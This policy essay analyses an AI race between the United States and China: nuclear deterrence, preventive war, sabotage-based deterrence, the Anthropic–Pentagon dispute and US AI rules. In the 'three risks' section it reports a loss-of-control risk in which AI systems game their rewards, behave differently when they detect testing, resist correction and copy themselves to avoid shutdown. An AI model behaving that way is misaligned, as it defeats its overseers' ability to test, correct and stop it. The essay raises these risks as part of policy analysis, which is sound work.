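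Much of the competition between intelligence agencies has no winner. A state that translates intercepts better than its rival gains an advantage, but the rival stays in the race and can improve. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to take few extra risks in a race for something like a new fighter jet, because coming second does a state little harm. The 80 percent risk in the first example applies only if the loser expects something close to subjugation. Such an outcome would require a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so.

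The models also assume that safety precautions always slow developers down. This is doubtful for many military uses, where a mistake wastes the time that the AI saved. The false report about the Chinese ship nearly started a dangerous operation and gave American commanders nothing useful. Even in a close race, states have reason to take precautions whose benefits outweigh any delay, so the race threatens only the others. How much those other precautions slow developers down depends on the rule. States can also be tempted to take more risks with a technology when it becomes safer, which Stafford, Trager and Dafoe call risk compensation.

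Treating each state as one player may hide the closest race. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, D is the lead between the best two teams, and at the frontier these are usually American companies. If they are almost level, D is close to zero, and a long national lead over China adds little safety. Enmity may be lower between two American companies than between Washington and Beijing, which would help, but each company would still lose customers and investors by coming second. Washington can use the national lead to be more cautious only if it gets American companies to slow down together. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians who face elections may choose policies that harm their country in the long run.

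### Past arms races and war

The disaster in these models is usually an accident with the technology, but an arms race might also end in war. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the statistical evidence for this as mixed. Lewis Fry Richardson (1960) and Michael Wallace (1979, 1982) found that wars were more common after rapid arming. Wallace's 1979 study covered 99 serious disputes involving major powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries, which made the connection look stronger.

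Later studies narrowed the finding. Horn reported in 1987 that short bursts of rapid arming did not make war more likely. Sample found in 1997 that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but not those involving nuclear buildups or bitter rivals.

Even a strong correlation would not prove that arms races cause wars, because states also arm when they expect to fight. The results also may not apply to AI. These researchers measured how fast states built up their forces, but a state could gain a large advantage in hacking without visibly changing its military budget. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and China is building more, so the cases in which Sample found no added danger may be the closest match to their rivalry. A nuclear rival might still consider attacking early if it expected AI to leave it defenseless.

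## When falling behind could lead to war

Nuclear weapons have so far limited what a lead in technology can achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on anything Russia would risk a nuclear war over. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave this example in a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Russia's second-strike capability protects it, because enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. If AI let one state eliminate its rivals' second-strike capability, falling behind would be far more dangerous than it is now, and rivals might go to war to prevent that.

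### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of only months in AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate its rivals for good. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation can help build the next, and progress could speed up sharply in an "intelligence explosion". If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that the resulting military advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

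Center for AI Safety head Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and current Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang wrote in 2025 that a state with a monopoly on such AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists them and Aschenbrenner among those who worry that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defense that nothing gets through.

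*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that a state could gain such an advantage only if its rivals lacked comparable AI and it could stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening retaliation. Lalwani described three ways to remove that threat. The leading state could destroy all of its rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back. It would also need to be confident of success, even though nobody can test an attack on a rival's whole arsenal. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even a state that alone had powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

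A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI gives a reason for caution whether or not nuclear deterrence survives advances in AI. If it does, the winner of the AI race won't rule the world. If it doesn't, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, which endangers everyone, including the winner.

### Finding every launcher

Unlike missile silos, submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find but easy to destroy once found. The most important capability gap here is therefore in intelligence, specifically one state's ability to find another's hidden nuclear forces.

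Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, which they hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. If a satellite last saw a truck 20 minutes ago and the truck can drive at 60 kilometers an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of that spot, an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If AI combined images, radar and intercepted signals quickly enough to cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to 79 square kilometers, one sixteenth as much, and an attacker would need far fewer warheads to cover it.

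Submarines are harder to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and the ocean is so noisy that submarines sometimes collide without detecting each other. AI might help find them by combining faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that measure surface wakes. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be disastrous.

An attacker needs to be extremely reliable to destroy all of a state's launchers. Suppose the state has 50, and the attacker finds and destroys each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5 percent. If the probability for each launcher is 0.99, the chance that none survives is about 60 percent.

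*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such a gamble would make sense. If a first strike succeeds with probability π and retaliation would do the attacker damage D, victory must be worth at least D(1 − π)/π, ignoring the cost of preparing the attack. The table applies this formula to the 50 launchers and treats all retaliation as equally bad.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives | Value that victory must have |
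|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% | About 190 times the cost of retaliation |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60% | About two-thirds of the cost |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% | About a twentieth of the cost |

Raising an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 99 percent turns an absurd attack into one that a desperate leader might consider. Small arsenals are much more exposed. If a country had only five launchers, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of destroying each one would have a 59 percent chance of destroying them all.

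In practice, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent. A new kind of netting that fooled the attacker's software could hide dozens at once. If all 50 launchers depended on the same trick, an attacker with a 90 percent chance against each one would have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all and a 10 percent chance of destroying none. Complete success would be much more likely than in the table, but so would complete failure, and the attacker couldn't find out beforehand which it would be.

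Strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Most academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favored "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, AI could make a first strike more tempting long before it could find every launcher.

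### Countermeasures

Many ways of hiding are cheap and don't require good AI. If trucks drive twice as fast, the area to search is four times as large. If a state adds 450 convincing decoys to its 50 launchers, an attacker has to destroy 500 objects. Submarine crews can release devices that play recordings of a submarine, and in a crisis a state could shoot down the satellites watching its trucks. Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, thinks AI could also help states deceive each other, which might cancel out its help in searching. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon goes further and argues that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome such countermeasures.

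Cutting off a rival's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that tells the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation automatically if its leadership was gone.

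Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, responds that attacks on nuclear forces have been physically possible but too expensive. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold. A state with a large lead could then afford a dense network of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival without such AI would still pay the old price for each new launcher.

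The cost figures offer weaker support than this suggests. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examined, research, development and overhead make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of this free, costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require much cheaper components and factory work, which Pimpale expects too but which is harder to achieve. In Pimpale's missile defense example, the cost of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it has to stop costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys. According to Winter-Levy, the United States may spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defense that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's.

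Speed is a bigger problem for the defender than cost. The United States began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). A 2026 paper published by OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old rate, and the last of the 12 planned submarines would not yet have had its first deployment.

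Countermeasures could therefore arrive too late, leaving one side exposed for a period. This has happened before to a lesser degree. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, though it was never good enough for a splendid first strike. Rivals would notice if a state covered the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it got better at analyzing data it already collected, and so wouldn't know that they needed new countermeasures.

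Large arsenals such as Russia's will probably keep their deterrent value unless AI progress becomes very fast. But fear of losing that value is also dangerous. A government that responds by moving launchers faster, or by letting junior officers decide to fire, makes accidents more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that nuclear powers may have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Fear of being left behind may also push states to put more AI into the systems that control their nuclear weapons, according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Horowitz (2026) expects states confident in their second-strike forces to be less likely to use AI in ways that could escalate a crisis at machine speed. This suggests that the United States could become less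 safe by making China doubt its own deterrent, even if Washington never intended to attack. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* criticizes the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Russia or China since.

### Why a weakening state might attack

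A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Since war destroys things they value, both sides should usually prefer a bargain. The political scientist Robert Powell explained in 2006 why they may fail to reach one even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep its promise.

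Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. Both value 1 received next period at 0.9 now, so 1 received in every period is worth 10. If they fight, the winner takes everything from then on, but war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 per period. The state falling behind has a 0.5 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 per period to it, or 4.0 in total.

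If the weakening state waits, its chance of winning falls to 0.2. The stronger state could then get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 per period by fighting, so it will never settle for less, and the weakening state can get at most 0.3. Even if the stronger state concedes everything today, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.7, so the weakening state does better by attacking now. If its chance of winning falls only to 0.3, it can get up to 0.4 per period later. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 4.6, which makes a peaceful bargain possible.

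The example is very sensitive to the cost of war. With a cost of 0.12 instead of 0.1, there is room for a bargain even if the chance of winning falls to 0.2. Nuclear weapons make war far more costly than that, which normally rules out a preventive attack. But a leader with a decisive strategic advantage could disarm its rival at no cost to itself and would have no reason to leave it anything, so waiting would be worth at most 1.0 to the rival. The rival would then prefer to fight now unless war cost it at least 0.4 per period, four times as much as in the first example.

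But the rival wouldn't know how far it would fall behind. Patell and Guest list three things it might doubt: whether AI can produce a decisive advantage at all, whether the United States is on track to get one, and whether Washington would use it to threaten other countries' survival. American promises of restraint would address the third. If the rival gave each of the three a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, the chance of all three would be 12.5 percent. War would then make sense for the rival only if losing its sovereignty were more than eight times as bad as the war. Few outcomes are eight times as bad as a nuclear war, though a government might think a limited attack wouldn't escalate.

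### How likely a preventive attack is

Patell and Guest describe a very wide range of opinion about how likely preventive war is, with analysts from RAND at the low end and Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. One of the RAND analysts, Zachary Burdette, wrote a 2025 working paper on the subject with Hiwot Demelash. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the point that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. In the title of an article that year, Burdette and three others said that AI could start a major war in six ways but probably wouldn't.

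The history of nuclear programs supports doubts that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival's AI project. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. A reactor or bomb factory is also a much clearer target than an AI project, which may be spread over several data centers that serve ordinary customers too.

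Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to fight over it. That could change quickly. President Trump has already written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might take that risk again if its rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

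A crisis over Taiwan could start a war without an attack on a data center. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. If Beijing believed it was about to fall permanently behind in AI, such a crisis would be harder to settle. A government could even go to war because it had misjudged the gap. Americans once misjudged the gap in bombers and missiles with the Soviet Union. RAND's low estimate seems right for now, but it depends largely on governments continuing to doubt that AI could leave them defenseless.

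### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would sabotage a threatening AI project long before they went to war over it, and that this could keep the peace. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies would first find out what a rival was building. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would follow, and finally missiles. A state that expected such attacks would gain nothing by rushing to build superintelligence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, defends the prediction that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

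One objection is that states might not detect a dangerous project in time. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and estimates of what it can do are often wrong. The proposal's supporters respond that the largest projects need enormous data centers and many employees, whose phones and messages spies can reach. These signs should reveal where a project is and roughly what it is for, but they are less likely to reveal that a small team has found a way to get much more from the same chips.

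Critics also doubt that rivals could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat fully automated AI research as the danger and leave ordinary AI services alone. But the boundary is unclear, because AI coding programs already do much of the engineering at AI labs. A company could automate a little more of the work each month without any single step appearing to justify an attack.

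The third objection is that sabotage could start a war. A missile aimed at a data center in Virginia would be an attack on the United States, whatever the attacker's reasons. Under the proposal, states would agree in advance on how to rank kinds of attack by severity, rely on cyberattacks, and build large data centers far from cities. The proposal also suggests inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project breaks the rules, so that states don't have to act on guesses.

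These measures would help, but they don't remove the tradeoff between deterring a rival and avoiding retaliation. Sabotage is safest when the victim mistakes it for an ordinary failure, but a government that doesn't know it has been attacked has no reason to be deterred. An open attack makes the threat clearer but is much more likely to provoke retaliation.

Sabotage may also achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. An AI developer can recover from some attacks even more easily, because it can keep copies of a model's weights on ordinary hard drives. An attacker might gain a few months by destroying chips. That could be enough to catch up, but the attacker would have to attack again whenever the leader pulled ahead.

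Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that states would try to sabotage a project that frightened them. It is much less certain that the result would be as stable as nuclear deterrence, in which each side can see most of the other's forces and knows what an attack would look like. By Powell's reasoning, sabotage lets a state act early with less destruction, which also makes an attack more tempting.

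### Three risks of a race to superintelligence

In their October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would expose the United States to three risks. It could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humans could lose control of the AI, which would leave China and the United States equally defeated.

This could happen without anyone building a hostile machine. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for doing what they want, but the rewards only approximate their aims, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn them. Good behavior in tests doesn't prove that a system is safe, because frontier models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes act differently. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off, so a superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction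 and could copy itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Racing makes this more likely by leaving less time for safety research and making governments more secretive. It also hinders cooperation on the problem between Chinese and American researchers. Having more developers adds to the danger, because they will disagree about what is safe and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone.

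Aschenbrenner used the same danger as an argument for racing. He argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make its systems safe, and that it could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues respond that this would work only if China didn't attack first and then either gave in or could be disarmed without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports Aschenbrenner in one respect, since a larger lead lets a cautious leader take more precautions, but it leaves out the possibility that the follower attacks.

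Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, and fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They cite Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls as evidence that even the United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. This evidence looked weaker a month later, when the United States tightened the controls again.

The third risk also changes the reasons for war. A government that feared only its rival's intentions might accept a believable promise, but a promise doesn't help if the rival can't control what it is building. This risk might also help rival governments cooperate, since neither gains if the other loses control. Rendall and colleagues want states to share ways of keeping AI under control, as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing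 such methods would reduce the third risk, but it could make war more likely, because a controllable superintelligence is also a more useful weapon.

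## What rules at home cost the state that adopts them

A government worried about these dangers can restrict its own companies and agencies without waiting for a rival to agree. The usual objection is that a rival with no such limits will pull ahead.

### The case against restrictions

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, rejects this objection in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) but quotes its supporters at length. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off." Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than copy European rules. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, complained that President Biden's 2023 executive order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same."

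AI companies have used the argument too. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that AI laws passed by individual US states could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has publicly supported regulation, but he told Congress in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries.

Most of these people see some value in safety, but they claim that gaining a month helps national security more than removing the danger a rule addresses, and that the winner of the race can write better rules later from a position of strength. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice".

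The Pentagon also argues that elected leaders, not software companies, should decide how the military fights. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use", in a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Someone could accept the Pentagon's argument and still want Congress to pass strict limits.

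### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

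In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

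Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

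Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, justified by a four-page memo from Under Secretary Emil Michael. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

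In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also said the company had demanded a role in approving operations. He later explained that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander could reasonably object to that. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could access an installed model, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it in the press.

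The courts have since disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief to the federal appeals court in Washington that each law supported a separate designation. Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled against it on August 27. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also found that the company didn't fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic. A week later Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

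The appeals court upheld the other designation two to one on September 25. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's job (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November.

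Nothing in Lin's account suggests that either limit stopped an operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon, by contrast, took months to replace Claude on classified systems. The limits could still have hampered the military later. Autonomous weapons are most useful when an enemy jams the link to the operator, and officers may avoid a tool if they are unsure what its maker allows.

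The dispute also shows how little one company's restraint can achieve. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. If the others accept all lawful uses, Anthropic's refusal affects only which model the military uses for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

### What NSPM-11 orders

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that made the Pentagon's position policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and says that America's competitors have deployed military AI with little regard for human oversight.

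The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and required a review every year after that. Other officials also had 90 days to write a general policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Within 120 days, agencies had to speed up the purchase of new models from several companies and draw up standard tests.

Agencies must also ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House. The memorandum doesn't specify whether a written limit like Anthropic's, which the company cannot technically enforce, counts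 as an ability to prevent use. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

NSPM-11 replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its guidance, which set the most specific limits. The guidance barred agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight. An intelligence report based solely on AI output had to carry a warning. A human had to remain involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

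None of these rules appears in the public text of NSPM-11, though it keeps some of the principles behind them. It forbids agencies to use AI for censorship, ideological bias or "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", requires testing, and holds commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. The Constitution and privacy laws also still apply. Rules that existed only in the guidance, such as the warning on AI reports, lapsed with it unless an agency has kept its own version. The president had not yet rescinded that rule when the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo circulated in spring 2026, so the rule was evidently not enough to stop it.

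Critics and defenders disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the civil liberties group EPIC accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights. But *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and the Biden-era Pentagon official Horowitz, finds more continuity than change. It is right about the general principles, but losing the specific rules matters because it is easier to check whether a report carries a warning than whether a commander feels responsible.

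Horowitz's co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memorandum doesn't settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. Nguyen wants Congress to decide. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to apply accountability rules, however the rules are worded.

Foreign governments share this doubt and have less information. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, calls the American limits "more of a policy posture than a credible political commitment". It adds that outsiders can't judge the rules on autonomous weapons while the details stay secret. A limit that rivals can't see can still prevent accidents, but it won't reassure them.

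### Reviewing models before release

Three days before NSPM-11 pushed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Trump signed an executive order that could slow the release of new models. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, mainly so that officials can assess the models' hacking abilities. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes this as a review before public release, but Fudan University's analysis describes it as access before release to other trusted partners. If Fudan's description is right, the banks and software makers that use early access to repair their systems may have to wait too.

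A month-long review of a new AI model reduces the United States' lead over China only slightly. The developer can keep training its next model during the review, and American agencies can study the new one before most other people can use it. The developer loses revenue, and its customers have to wait for the model.

Ten days after the system began, the government used a much stronger power. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were now subject to export controls. According to Fudan University's account of press reports, the controls covered everyone outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. Officials feared that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence services would obtain the models. Anthropic then disabled both for everyone, probably because it couldn't quickly check every user's nationality. The NSA reportedly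 kept using the older Mythos Preview. Access to the newer models returned on July 1.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days. At the recent rate, the tasks that the best models can complete get about 13 percent longer in that time. The damage to trust may have lasted longer, because foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without notice.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, described the result as licensing in practice, meaning that a company needs permission before it acts and the government can refuse it. The June 2 order disclaims any such requirement. But OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and every developer now knows what happened to Anthropic. Developers have more reason to comply with a request when the official making it can follow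 it with an export control letter.

Others can fairly reply that this isn't licensing, because no law requires developers to submit models and no official has to approve them. Sacks and his allies wanted to keep it that way, and the final order was less strict than early drafts. But the difference matters less to a developer than it sounds, because a company may face the same delay as under a formal license without being able to predict it. A formal license would come with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about how the current system works, according to The Information.

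### Whether deregulation pays

Abiri argues that giving up rules to gain speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow innovation enough to matter, and getting ahead adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

His evidence that leads vanish quickly includes votes on the website Arena, where the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Percentages like these are a poor measure. The lag in months supports him better, since Chinese models were only about four to six months behind in summer 2026. But they have trailed continuously since 2023. Each short American lead has been replaced by another, so American agencies could have had somewhat better models the whole time.

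A short lead also makes delay more dangerous for the country that holds it. If the United States is five months ahead, a rule that delays all its developers by six months puts it behind. Abiri's point that leads are short therefore supports his case only if the rules he wants cause little delay.

He argues that they can be. When Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, authorization took 40 percent less time than usual. In the United States, the median review of a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and work to fixed deadlines. These results support giving regulators money and deadlines, but they don't show that a review is faster than no review, and 9.9 months is longer than the American lead in AI. Some of his other evidence is less relevant. He presents one survey as early data on AI regulation, but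 the investors surveyed were answering questions about digital assets, the market that includes cryptocurrencies.

Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. The process delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months. At the current rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would triple in that time. But later applicants usually needed only weeks, once the paperwork was standard. By early September 2023, 11 companies reportedly had approval, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. New rules may therefore cause the longest delays in their first months, when neither officials nor companies know how to apply them.

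The case is also a rebuttal to Sacks's complaint about Biden's order, because China's binding rules took effect two months before Biden signed it. Those rules, however, were as much about political content as safety.

Whether moving faster makes a state safer depends on which rules it skips. Abiri discusses propaganda and hacking in the near term, then biological weapons, then AI that nobody controls. He recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to show, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would hardly slow an intelligence agency. They would not stop a foreign propagandist who runs an open-weight model and leaves off the label, but screening could make it harder for a terrorist to obtain a dangerous virus.

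He says much less about military deregulation, and his case against it is weaker. A commander who gets a good tool a year late can lose people because of the delay. The best evidence for caution is the false report about the Chinese ship and the strike on the school in Minab. In both cases, checking would have helped the United States as well as the people at risk.

Abiri shows that opponents of regulation often overstate its costs, though not that it has none. The costs seem to depend mainly on how long a rule delays a useful system and whether work can continue in the meantime.

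### Rules that exempt the spies

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law of any major power, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. European spy agencies can therefore use AI in ways that the Act forbids for police. If the police later borrow an agency's system, the Act applies to that use.

The Act still affects agencies indirectly, despite the exemption. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe has to follow the rules for such models even if an intelligence service is one of its customers. If the company delays its European release to avoid the rules, the service may have to wait or negotiate separately.

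China reaches a similar result by limiting what its rules cover. Beijing dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 measures and applied the final version only to products for the public. Companies offering those products still had to file details of their algorithms and uphold "core socialist values". A ministry that installs a model on its own computers to search intercepted calls isn't offering a product to the public, so these measures don't slow it down.

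American civilian rules have usually left national security systems to separate memoranda such as NSPM-11. Consumer protection could therefore weaken American intelligence agencies mostly by limiting the supply of models. Other laws do bind these agencies, including limits on surveillance, but most of them predate today's AI.

### What keeping pace would mean

Rules can become outdated while officials are still writing them. METR estimates that the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, which implies about tenfold growth in a year. At a slower rate, doubling every seven months, it would still more than triple in a year.

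| Procedure | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review of a new model | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 90-day policy review | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 120-day purchasing reform | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| Annual review | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Two-year legislative process | About 100 times | 11 times |

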